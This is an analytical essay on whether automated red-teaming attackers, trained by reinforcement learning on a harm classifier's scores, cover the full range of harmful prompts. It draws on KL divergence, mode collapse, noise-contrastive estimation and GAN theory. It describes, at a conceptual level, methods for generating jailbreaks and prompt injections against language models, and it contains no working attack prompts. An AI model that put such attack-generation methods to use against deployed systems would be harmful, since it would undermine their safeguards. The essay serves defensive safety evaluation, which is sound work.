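# Can an automated red-teaming attacker trained on a harm classifier cover the space of harmful prompts?

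## How automated red-teaming works and why coverage is in doubt

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out what harmful output it can produce. Testers used to do all of this by hand, typing in prompts, reading the responses and recording the failures. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the prompts and can produce hundreds of thousands of them.

Much current work builds on the design in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One language model, the attacker, writes test prompts, and the tested model responds. A third model, the harm classifier, is trained to estimate the probability that a response is harmful, and it scores each one. Perez and colleagues wanted diverse prompts to "maximize test coverage", though they warned that the method is not an exhaustive search. Coverage here means the share of prompts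 worth finding that lie in regions the attacker reaches. A single step of training already shows reasons to doubt that a classifier's score can produce this coverage.

### One training step

The attacker starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, the base model, which already writes fluent text. It samples a prompt, x, and the tested model responds. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The harm score h(x) is therefore the classifier's mean harm probability over the tested model's responses to x. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the attacker's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring prompts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The updated attacker samples new prompts for the next step.

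*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a Microsoft experiment in which the attacker received descriptions of 96 harmful behaviors from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and wrote 16 prompts for each, or 1,536 per batch. The classifier's verdict was yes or no, and success was the only reward. Each prompt's weight in the update was the difference between its reward and the average for its group of 16, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

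If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. This happened often early in training, when only 39% of the groups carried any signal. Successful prompts very probably existed for most of the other behaviors, since by the end Tava's attackers could break the original tested model within eight tries on every one of 26 separate behaviors. The early attacker had not written those prompts, so the classifier could not score them.

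### Likelihood and the policy gradient

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. The probability of a whole text, written p_g(x) for the attacker, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A 20-token prompt in which each token has probability one in ten has a probability of 10^−20 and a log-probability of about −46.

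The gradient of the log-probability, ∇ log p_g(x), lists the rate at which log p_g(x) changes as each parameter changes. A small step of the parameters along this gradient raises the probability of x more than any other step of the same size. Texts that resemble x usually become more probable too, and because all probabilities must sum to one, some other texts become less probable.

Maximum likelihood, the standard way of training language models, takes a collection of example texts and moves the parameters along the average of their gradients. In plain words, it raises the probability of the given examples. Let p* be the target distribution, the distribution over harmful prompts that the attacker should reproduce. If the examples come from p*, their average gradient estimates

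E_{p*}[∇ log p_g(x)],

where E_{p*} stands for the average over prompts drawn from p*. This is the likelihood gradient. Every kind of prompt in the target enters the average in proportion to its share there, including kinds that the attacker has never produced.

Red-teaming starts without such a collection, so the training step raises something else: the expected harm score E_{p_g}[h(x)], which is the sum of p_g(x)h(x) over all possible prompts. With the tested model held fixed, only p_g(x) depends on the attacker's parameters. Its gradient equals p_g(x) ∇ log p_g(x), by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and so

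∇ E_{p_g}[h(x)] = E_{p_g}[h(x) ∇ log p_g(x)].

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, this expression is called the policy gradient. Developers estimate it by sampling prompts from the attacker, multiplying each prompt's gradient by its score and averaging the results. Subtracting a constant from the scores makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value, which is why Tava's updates subtract the group average. The formula does not require differentiating through the tested model or the classifier, so developers can attack a model they can only query.

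Both gradients are averages of ∇ log p_g(x), but the likelihood gradient averages over the target distribution, while the policy gradient averages over the prompts the attacker writes. Tava's three runs produced 110,592 training prompts in total. A kind of prompt that the attacker writes once in ten million attempts would appear about 0.01 times, on average, across those runs, so it could have a perfect harm score and still have no effect on training.

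### Forward and reverse KL

Statisticians have a standard pair of measures for this asymmetry. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two distributions, and its value depends on the order in which one takes them:

Forward KL: KL(p*||p_g) = E_{p*}[log(p*(x)/p_g(x))]

Reverse KL: KL(p_g||p*) = E_{p_g}[log(p_g(x)/p*(x))]

Forward and reverse KL are each zero only when the two distributions are identical. Forward KL averages over the target, so it becomes large when the attacker gives almost no probability to prompts the target contains. Reverse KL averages over the attacker's own output, so it becomes large when the attacker writes prompts the target lacks.

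In a made-up example, the target contains two kinds of prompt, A and B, in equal parts, and the attacker writes A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%. Forward KL is about 2.8, and it grows without limit as the attacker's share of B shrinks toward zero. Reverse KL is about 0.69 and can't exceed log 2, or 0.693, even if the attacker never writes B. A second attacker writes A, B and a harmless kind, C, equally often. It covers both kinds in the target and its forward KL is only 0.41, but its reverse KL is infinite because the target never contains C.

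For good coverage, forward KL should be small, and maximum likelihood minimizes it. The logarithm in the formula splits into log p*(x) minus log p_g(x), and the attacker's parameters affect only the second term, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing E_{p*}[log p_g(x)].

Reinforcement learning for red-teaming usually includes a KL term too, but a different one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, write the common objective as the expected harm score minus λ KL(p_g||p_0), where p_0 is the base model and λ sets the penalty's strength. This reverse KL term measures distance from ordinary text, mainly to keep the prompts readable. It discourages narrowing only mildly. An attacker that keeps half of the base model's distribution intact and drops the other half incurs a penalty of only λ log 2, and developers often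 set λ low.

### Mode collapse

An attacker trained only to maximize the expected harm score gets no reward for breadth. If one prompt has the maximum harm score of 1, the attacker can maximize its expected score by writing only that prompt. This would be an example of mode collapse, in which a generator concentrates on a few kinds of output when many would do. According to Lee and colleagues, most reinforcement learning algorithms put most of their probability on the actions with the highest reward, and often end with a policy that generates a single prompt. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier trained attackers as repeating nearly identical successful attacks.

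In practice the collapse is usually partial. Tava followed three runs in which the tested model was also retrained periodically, and measured the attacker against the original version of that model. The attack success rate on the first try, as judged by the classifier, rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Meanwhile, the spread among prompts written for the same behavior fell by 37% to 39%. Spread here is the average distance between the prompts' embeddings, which are numerical summaries that place similar texts close together. Part of the fall comes from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have closer embeddings. After a rough correction for length, the fall is 28% to 32%.

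The kinds of attack also shifted. Hypothetical framing made up 14% of successful attacks in the first three batches of the runs and 63% in the last three, while format transformation dropped from 53% to 16%. An automatic procedure assigned these labels, and no human checked them. The runs also differed a good deal. In the last batch, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another. Two of the three attackers became more varied during the first few updates before they narrowed. Tava had no comparison run in which the tested model stayed fixed, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing comes from the reward alone.

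*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that an attacker trained against a single opponent often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. But *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that its more successful trained attackers also tended to write more diverse attacks, although the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. So training on a score does not always make an attacker narrower as it becomes more successful, though nothing in that training prevents narrowing.

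An attacker that avoided collapse would not necessarily have good coverage either. Tava uses the untrained attacker's spread as the baseline, so a trained attacker could keep all of that spread and still miss every region that the untrained attacker rarely reaches.

### What depends on coverage

Developers use the prompts they find to improve the safety of models and to evaluate them, as OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes. To improve safety, they train the tested model on the prompts so that it learns to refuse. In evaluation, the prompts support the claim that somebody has tested the model. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built an automated red-teaming system and met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" ahead of schedule.

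If the attacker misses a region of harmful prompts, training on its prompts is less likely to protect the model there, and an evaluation that uses its prompts won't reveal the weakness.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a tested model in alternation. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% for the best version of the tested model. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) unlike those the attacker wrote, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker collapse onto a narrow set of framings, and they offer this as a possible explanation. It is plausible, but not the only one. A competing training method brought the same starting model down to 10.3% on DAN, but that method differed in more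 than the variety of its attacks. On a third benchmark, WildJailbreak, the rate fell from 85.9% to 21.2%, which suggests that the model also learned to refuse some prompts unlike the attacker's.

In training its model GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-Red, an attacker that specializes in prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override the instructions a model ought to follow. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This rate is an average over p_g, so it describes only the prompts that GPT-Red writes. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on material they had kept out of its training, including a whole domain of coding tasks, and there it resisted between a little over 50% and 89% of attacks. The comparison is loose because these were indirect injections, planted in places such as web pages and files, and the team had picked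 some of them for their strength. The model also withstood every human-written attack in a dataset from a 2025 competition. Still, 0.05% would be a poor guide to the failure rate on attacks in general, and Wallace and colleagues do not present it as one. They note that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, and they plan to "broaden coverage" in these areas.

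Published figures for coverage itself are scarcer. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, notes that coverage has become an explicit objective in red-teaming AI agents. It adds that the red-teaming pipeline for Google's Gemini 4 rewards novel techniques, but that no division of the space into strategies and no coverage numbers have been published for it.

Maximum likelihood would push the attacker toward covering all of p*, but it needs examples from p*, and a developer who already had a representative collection of the prompts that break a model would have little use for an attacker. The developer instead has a score for each prompt the attacker has already written. Perez and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both, at one stage of their methods, keep the successful prompts and train on them with maximum likelihood. But a language model found those prompts itself, so imitating them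 reproduces the gaps in its search. A classifier can sometimes provide a great deal of information about a distribution, and two established ways of fitting generative models, noise-contrastive estimation and generative adversarial networks, both depend on one. Can a harm score provide as much information and replace the missing examples?

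## Stating what the attacker is supposed to cover

A harm score can replace examples from p* only if somebody has defined p*, and papers on red-teaming often leave it undefined. To compare possible choices of p*, suppose that every prompt belongs to one of five regions, which could be topics, attack styles or combinations of the two, and that all prompts in a region have the same harm score.

| Region | Share of the base model's prompts | Harm score |
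|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.9809 | 0 |

A and B are the easy ones to find. C works as well as B, but the base model writes it 40 times less often. D is fairly common but less reliable. E contains all the harmless prompts.

### Three meanings of coverage

Covering the harmful prompts could mean that an attacker gives every harmful region some probability, that its probabilities match a target distribution, or that the prompts it wrote over a whole training run include some from every region. An attacker can meet one of these standards and fail the other two.

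It is easy to give every region some probability, because a language model assigns a positive probability to every token and therefore to every prompt. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns models that grade reasoning, shows formally that if training maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty, and the reference model gives every output some probability, then the best solution does too. The paper presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but the probability can be very small. The best solution multiplies each reference-model probability by exp(h(x)/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. With λ = 0.02, the attacker in the example would write a prompt from D about once in 80 million attempts.

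A useful standard needs a limit on how rare is too rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, provide one in their study of how pretraining prepares a language model for later training. In the notation used here, they draw prompts from the target and compute the density ratio p*(x)/p_g(x), which is large where the attacker under-samples. They then ask how much of the target has a ratio of at least N:

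Cov_N(p*||p_g) = P_{x~p*}[p*(x)/p_g(x) ≥ N]

The measure is the fraction of the target that the attacker misses, so lower is better. Coverage is one minus this fraction. A prompt counts as reached if the attacker under-samples it by a factor of less than N, where N is roughly the number of samples one can draw.

Matching is much more demanding, since p_g(x) must equal p*(x) for every prompt. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) train an attacker to write each prompt with probability proportional to its harm score. They prove that, if all scores are positive, the training loss reaches zero only when the attacker matches that distribution. But they write that the main goal of red-teaming is to find diverse high-scoring kinds of prompt, and that perfect matching matters less.

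A claim about a whole run concerns all the prompts collected by the end, regardless of the attacker's state at that point. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) states such a claim as a constraint that the final set of prompts must expose failures in every threat category on a list. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which attacks AI agents, counts the combinations of risk category and strategy among its samples and reports that the number keeps growing as it generates more. This running count can't fall, so an attacker that collapses late in the run still gets credit for its earlier prompts.

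The standard can also be very easy to meet. If the untrained base model in the example wrote 110,592 prompts, as many as Tava's three runs together, about 11 would come from C and more than 400 from each of A, B and D. It would reach every harmful region without any training, although 98% of its prompts would be harmless. A claim of this kind therefore means little without the number of prompts it took.

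### What red-teaming papers claim

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) say in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that an ideal method would identify all the prompts that elicit an unwanted response. They rightly distinguish coverage from diversity, since a handful of very dissimilar prompts is diverse but covers little. Their claim is about the whole training run, because they evaluate every prompt the attacker generated during it. But their evidence consists of average dissimilarities in wording and meaning, which measure diversity. They can show that their method produces more varied prompts than earlier ones, but not how much of the full range of harmful prompts is left, because they don't know that range.

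Beutel and colleagues ask for attacks that are "diverse and effective", and add in a footnote that diversity is hard to define. They name no target distribution and no list of regions that the attacker must reach, so their problem statement doesn't commit them to any of the three meanings. They acknowledge that red-teaming research rests on differing, unstated assumptions about which attacks are worth finding. Wallace and colleagues describe similar aims for OpenAI's GPT-Red. They want an attacker that can produce several types of attack for the same goal and doesn't settle on one style, but they don't assign weights to the attacks.

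*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) claims "wide coverage of the multi-mode distribution" for the prompts pooled from all its rounds. The target distribution is p_0(x)exp(h(x)/β)/Z, where β is a constant and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Yun and colleagues retrain the tested model at intervals and restart the attacker each time. Retraining changes h(x), and therefore the target, so the pool mixes samples aimed at several different distributions. Although the wording of the claim suggests matching a distribution, matching any one of these would not establish it.

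### A harmful set and its threshold

One way to avoid choosing a distribution is to define a set. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) defines the harmful set as all prompts whose responses meet a criterion for being unsafe, typically a threshold on a safety classifier's score. It treats all prompts in the set equally, so a prompt whose response scores 0.96 is no better than one whose response scores 0.83. This is reasonable because the scores often express the classifier's confidence, classifiers make mistakes, and a person might well find the lower-scoring response worse.

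The threshold still greatly affects what the attacker has to cover. At 0.5, the harmful set in the example contains A, B, C and D, and D accounts for 26% of the base model's harmful prompts. At 0.7, D no longer counts as harmful, and an attacker that ignores it has perfect coverage. Hong and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting results over a range of thresholds.

When the threshold applies to an average over many responses, it also excludes prompts that only occasionally get harmful responses. A prompt that gets a clearly harmful response one time in twenty has an average harm score of about 0.05. It would fall outside either set, but a million uses of it would produce about 50,000 harmful responses.

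The set also includes the classifier's false alarms. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that led a version of Llama 2 with extensive safety training to give responses that a classifier judged toxic. One published example is an innocuous question about being a doctor. The model's reply was polite and rather confused, but the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being toxic. Under a threshold definition, that question counts as harmful, and an attacker gets credit for finding it.

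### Why equal weights fail

The share of harmful prompts that an attacker has covered depends on how much weight each prompt gets. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many harmful prompts. One can keep adding irrelevant sentences to a prompt that works, and at least some of the longer versions will work too. The weights must add up to one, but equal weights would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise.

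A limit on length makes the uniform distribution possible, but the limit determines the result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many strings of 21 tokens as of 20. If the harmful fraction is about the same at each length, a limit of 21 tokens puts 99.998% of the weight on prompts of exactly 21 tokens. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and the harmful ones would mostly be gibberish that the classifier happens to flag. This is a practical concern, because Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers score gibberish at about 0.2 to 0.3.

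Their own target, proportional to the harm score alone, has the same problem, since it requires the sum of h(x) over all prompts to be finite. They suggest adding a small constant to every score to keep it positive, which makes the sum infinite unless prompt length is limited. In practice, they limit the search with a separate filter that rejects prompts containing very improbable tokens.

Zhao and colleagues aim to cover the "semantic space" uniformly, by which they mean the embedding space. A uniform distribution over directions in that space exists, but which prompts it covers evenly depends on the embedding model, because another model would arrange the same prompts differently. Parts of the space may also correspond to no sensible prompt.

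A language model provides a weighting that avoids the infinite sum, since its probabilities for finite strings normally add up to one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) constructs one exception, a generator with a two-letter alphabet that can go on writing forever and whose finite strings have a total probability of only one third. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that many popular families of language model don't have this defect. Multiplying such a model's probabilities by harm scores, which are at most one, keeps the total finite.

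### Candidate targets

This suggests a first candidate, the base model conditioned on harm:

p*(x) = p_0(x)h(x)/Z

Suppose we draw prompts from the base model, let the tested model respond to each, and keep each prompt with a probability equal to the classifier's score. The prompts we keep follow p*, and Z is the fraction we keep. In the example, Z is 0.0162, or about one prompt in 62.

When the criterion is yes or no, this target has a further justification. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, among all distributions containing only outputs that meet the criterion, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. It removes the outputs that fail and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) uses the same kind of target for mathematical proofs, with a proof checker determining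 which proofs are valid.

The table compares it with the target from *Active Attacks*, taking β = 0.1, and with equal weights for the four harmful regions.

| Region | p_0(x)h(x)/Z | p_0(x)exp(h(x)/0.1)/Z | Equal weight per harmful region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.7% | 78.7% | 25% |
| B | 22.2% | 19.1% | 25% |
| C | 0.6% | 0.5% | 25% |
| D | 18.5% | 1.2% | 25% |
| E | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

The same attacker, writing only prompts from A and B, covers 81% of the first target, 98% of the second and 50% of the third.

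Conditioning the base model on harm still favors the prompts that the base model writes often. C gets 0.6% because the base model rarely writes it, however much damage it might do. How often the model writes each kind of prompt also depends on the instruction it receives. Kwon and colleagues use one fixed instruction, while Hong and colleagues sample many. Small errors in the harm score matter too, because E is so large. If the classifier gave harmless prompts an average score of 0.01 instead of 0, E would make up 38% of the target.

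Lee and colleagues use a related target that multiplies a harm term by a base-model term, with a separate constant for the sharpness of each. They show that the base-model term can strongly dominate. Two of their attacker's prompts have nearly the same harm term, but the target makes the 10-word prompt more than 10^24 times as probable as the 17-word one. Longer prompts need not be rare as a group, because there are far more of them. Still, the developer chooses the constants, and no setting is obviously correct.

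Giving each category equal weight is attractive when a rare category may be as important as a common one. Here it raises C from 0.6% to 25%. But the weights depend on how someone drew up the list. If an editor splits A into two categories, each of the five gets 20% and A's combined share rises from 25% to 40%. The categories also need to be separate, and *AutoPI* notes that two existing lists of prompt-attack techniques have overlapping categories. An unlisted type of attack gets no weight. Someone also still has to decide which prompts within a category matter more.

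A third candidate is the distribution of harmful prompts that people actually send. This is the natural choice for predicting how often a deployed model will cause harm. Beutel and colleagues penalize long attacks partly because real people are more likely to come across short, simple ones, and Zhao and colleagues justify diversity by the wide range of ways people use a deployed model. But ordinary users and determined attackers send different prompts, and a developer has no record of either for a model it hasn't released. Human attackers also adapt, so if somebody publishes a prompt from C that works, C could quickly become the most common region in real traffic. An automated attacker that matched the base-model target perfectly would still make only 0.6% of its attempts there.

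Of the three, a developer can calculate only the base model conditioned on harm, up to the constant Z, using the base model, tested model and classifier they already have. This makes it the fairest test of whether a harm score can replace missing examples, and p* refers to this distribution in the calculations that follow.

### What an omission costs

Suppose an attacker copies p* except that it never writes prompts from D, and scales up the other regions to fill the gap. D had 18.5% of the target, so every remaining probability is 1/(1 − 0.185) times what it should be. The reverse KL is the natural logarithm of this factor, or 0.20 nats. Omitting C instead gives a reverse KL of 0.006 nats. The forward KL is infinite in both cases, because the target contains prompts that the attacker never writes. Dropping D would even raise the attacker's success rate, since its average harm score would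 rise from 0.87 to 0.94.

This is why Kruszewski and colleagues describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak of the target) and forward KL as "mass-covering". They add that covering everything often means giving some probability to poor outputs.

Real attackers never give any prompt a probability of exactly zero, which changes both sides of the comparison. The target excludes E entirely, while any language model gives harmless prompts at least a tiny probability. As Dymetman points out, the reverse KL to such a target is then always infinite. The figures of 0.20 and 0.006 apply only if we ignore harmless prompts.

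If the attacker writes D once in a million prompts and keeps the other regions in proportion, forward KL becomes finite, at 2.08 nats. If it does the same with C, forward KL is only 0.04 nats. Forward KL penalizes omissions according to the target's weights, so a region with a small weight can nearly vanish while forward KL stays low. If the four regions had equal weights, the same neglect of C would give a forward KL of 2.89 nats.

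A lower forward KL also doesn't always mean better coverage. The untrained base model has a forward KL of 3.97 nats, almost twice that of the attacker that neglects D, because it puts most of its probability on E. But it doesn't under-sample any harmful region by more than a factor of 59. With N = 1,000, it covers the whole target, while the attacker that neglects D covers 81.5%. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence improved steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse.

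A sufficiently small forward KL guarantees good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that the uncovered share of the target is at most the forward KL divided by (log N − 1). For N = 1,000 and a forward KL of 0.1, this means at least 98.3% of the target is covered. The attacker that writes C once in a million prompts easily meets this standard.

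## What noise-contrastive estimation and adversarial networks learn

Noise-contrastive estimation and generative adversarial networks both fit a model to a distribution by training a classifier. The classifier receives a mix of samples, half from the target distribution p* and half from another source, and estimates D(x), the probability that a sample x came from p*. (D(x) is unrelated to region D in the example.) Both methods therefore need samples from p*, which a red-teaming developer lacks. But they show exactly what information about p* a classifier must have to give an attacker the likelihood gradient, and what happens when training uses the same information differently.

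Both methods score the classifier with the same value function,

V = E_{p*}[log D(x)] + E_{p_gen}[log(1 − D(x))],

where p_gen is the other source. V is zero for a classifier that is always right and certain, and −2 log 2, or about −1.39, for one that answers ½ every time.

To find the best possible classifier, take a single x. Its contribution to V is p*(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p*(x)/D(x) = p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

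D(x) = p*(x)/(p*(x) + p_gen(x)).

A prompt that is four times as common in the target as in the other source should get D(x) = 0.8. Rearranging the formula gives p*(x)/p_gen(x) = D(x)/(1 − D(x)), so a classifier trained only to tell the two sources apart also provides an estimate of their density ratio.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced this method in *Noise-contrastive estimation*. The other source is a noise distribution, p_n, which the statistician picks in advance and never changes. The model to be fitted, p_m, is part of the classifier, whose output has to take the form

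D(x) = p_m(x)/(p_m(x) + p_n(x)).

This is the formula for the optimal classifier with the model p_m in place of the target p*, so the classifier is optimal only if p_m equals p*.

Noise-contrastive estimation was designed for unnormalized models, which give the relative probabilities of outputs but not their scale. The target p_0(x)h(x)/Z is such a model when Z is unknown. Maximum likelihood can't estimate the scale as a parameter, because the likelihood rises without limit as the scale increases. Noise-contrastive estimation can, because too large a scale makes the classifier mistake noise for real data, which lowers V. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) prove that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, V has a single maximum, at p_m = p*. The noise must have positive probability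 wherever the target does, because the method can't infer the target in regions without noise samples.

This condition is easy to meet, but noise that meets it can still be nearly useless. The gradient of V shows why. With p_n fixed, the gradient of log D(x) is (1 − D(x)) ∇ log p_m(x), and the gradient of log(1 − D(x)) is −D(x) ∇ log p_m(x). Averaging over the two sources and collecting terms gives

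∇V = Σ_x [p_n(x)/(p_m(x) + p_n(x))] (p*(x) − p_m(x)) ∇ log p_m(x).

Without the factor in square brackets, this would be the likelihood gradient of a normalized model, E_{p*}[∇ log p_m(x)]. The p_m(x) term would sum to zero, because Σ p_m(x) ∇ log p_m(x) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one.

The factor in brackets is close to zero wherever the model gives x a much higher probability than the noise does. Suppose the noise consists of random strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the model gives each token of a sensible 20-token prompt a probability of one in ten. That prompt is then about 10^74 times more probable under the model than under the noise, so the factor is about 10^−74. The classifier can tell prompts from gibberish almost perfectly without learning which prompts are more common than others. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles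 the data in some respect, and in their 2010 paper they suggest fitting a preliminary model to the data and using that as the noise.

### Copying the model into the noise

Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, takes this suggestion to its limit by copying the model after every training step and using the copy as the noise for the next step. He calls this self-contrastive estimation.

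At the start of each step p_n(x) = p_m(x), so the factor in brackets is exactly ½ for every x, and

∇V = ½ Σ_x (p*(x) − p_m(x)) ∇ log p_m(x) = ½ E_{p*}[∇ log p_m(x)].

This is half the likelihood gradient, and doubling the step size makes up for the half. Goodfellow's own proof takes the two expectations in V separately and shows that the one over the noise contributes nothing. (A printed line of it lacks a derivative sign, but the result is correct.)

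When the model and the noise are identical, the classifier outputs ½ for every prompt and V is −2 log 2, at every step of training. There is still a gradient because the noise is a copy of the model that stays fixed while the model's parameters change. If a prompt is more common in the target than in the copy, raising the model's probability for that prompt makes the classifier slightly better than chance. The next copy removes this advantage, so V never improves over the run even though the model does.

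The average over p* in the result comes from the first term of V, which uses the real examples. The model's own samples add only random variation. Self-contrastive estimation therefore recovers the likelihood gradient from the same data that maximum likelihood would use more directly.

### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed generative adversarial networks in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They keep V, but the model to be trained is now the generator, p_g, which supplies the samples that don't come from the target. The discriminator is an ordinary neural network that doesn't contain the model. Training alternates between changing the discriminator to raise V and changing the generator to lower it.

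The original generators produced images. A small change in the generator's parameters changes an image slightly, so one can differentiate V through the image. This doesn't work for text, because tokens are discrete. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) lists the policy gradient as one way around this. The update is then an average of ∇ log p_g(x) over the generator's own samples, each weighted according to D(x), just as a red-teaming attacker's update depends on the harm score. The tutorial describes adversarial training in general as "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". The generator learns about the training data only through the discriminator, and the reward changes during training because the discriminator does.

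Which weights would turn this update into the likelihood gradient? Goodfellow answers the question in the 2014 paper on distinguishability. Let the generator minimize E_{p_g}[f(x)] for some cost f(x). With f held fixed, the policy gradient formula gives the gradient of this cost as

Σ_x p_g(x) f(x) ∇ log p_g(x).

Maximizing the likelihood means descending along −Σ p*(x) ∇ log p_g(x). The two sums agree if p_g(x)f(x) = −p*(x), so the cost has to be

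f(x) = −p*(x)/p_g(x),

give or take a constant. In the adversarial game the cost is log(1 − D(x)). With the best possible discriminator, this equals

f(x) = −log(1 + p*(x)/p_g(x)).

The table compares the weights on a sample, which are the negated costs. The last column shows the variant log D(x), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues recommend in practice.

| Density ratio p*(x)/p_g(x) | Likelihood | Adversarial game | Variant |
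|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 |

Adding a constant to every weight in a column doesn't change the expected gradient, so only the differences within a column matter. A ratio of 100 means the generator produces a sample 100 times too rarely. Likelihood training gives such a sample a weight 99 higher than that of a sample produced at the right frequency. The difference is 3.9 in the adversarial game and 0.68 in the variant.

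Goodfellow and colleagues adopted the log D(x) variant because the discriminator confidently rejects nearly all generated samples early in training, and log(1 − D(x)) is almost the same for all of them. By contrast, log D(x) is clearly lower for a very bad sample than for a moderately bad one. This helps the generator stop producing bad samples, but pushes it even less than the original game does toward the kinds of samples it produces too rarely.

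The discriminator contains all the information that likelihood training needs, since D(x)/(1 − D(x)) is the density ratio. Using it that way, in Goodfellow's words, "requires that we abandon the distinguishability game". His derivation shows that a discriminator that maximizes V cannot make the generator's expected gradient match maximum likelihood. His abstract says this of every possible discriminator, which is too broad. A discriminator with D(x) = 1 − exp(−p*(x)/p_g(x)) would supply exactly the required cost, although training on V doesn't produce one.

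*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) instead derives a different adversarial game for each f-divergence, a large family of mismatch measures that includes forward and reverse KL. In the forward KL game, the discriminator can output any real number T(x), and the best value is 1 + log(p*(x)/p_g(x)). At that value, the generator's loss, −exp(T(x) − 1), equals −p*(x)/p_g(x). An adversarial game can therefore have the likelihood gradient, at least on average.

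### Rare samples with huge weights

But the average is hard to estimate. Suppose an attacker writes a prompt from region B of the example once in a million attempts and keeps the other harmful regions in proportion. B makes up 22% of the target, so the density ratio is about 222,000 in B and 0.78 in the other regions.

Suppose the attacker writes batches of 1,536 prompts, as in Tava's experiment, and we weight each prompt by its density ratio. About 650 batches in 651 contain nothing from B, and their average weight is 0.78. The remaining batch has an average weight of about 145. The mean over many batches is 1, as it should be, but almost every batch leaves the attacker's behavior as it was, and the rare exception produces a very large step because of a single prompt. Estimating the mean weight with a standard error of 10% takes about five million prompts.

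With 1,536 real examples from p*, about 340 would come from B, each with a weight of 1. The expected gradient is the same in both cases, but it is far easier to estimate by sampling from the target than from an attacker that undersamples part of it.

Goodfellow describes the same problem for an untrained generator. Nearly all its samples have very low density ratios, so the few that resemble real data dominate the estimate. He concludes that the variance is too high for practical use. Any method that divides a score by p_g(x), as inverse probability scaling does, has to handle such rare, very large values.

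In the adversarial game, the weight on a prompt from B is only 12.3, compared with 0.58 for the other regions. This removes the spikes but also most of the correction. Suppose the attacker has one parameter per region, the logarithm of the region's relative frequency. The likelihood gradient on B's parameter is 0.22, while the game's gradient is 0.000012, about 19,000 times smaller.

### A different gradient with the same optimum

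A smaller gradient in the right direction can still lead to the right place. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues prove that it does under ideal conditions. They put the best discriminator into V and obtain

V = −log 4 + KL(p*||m) + KL(p_g||m), where m = (p* + p_g)/2.

Each KL term is zero only if its two distributions are identical, so V has its minimum, −log 4, only at p_g = p*. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of mismatch, which treats p_g and p* alike and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693. "Generative Adversarial Nets" also proves that p_g converges to p* if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's updates are small changes to the probabilities themselves.

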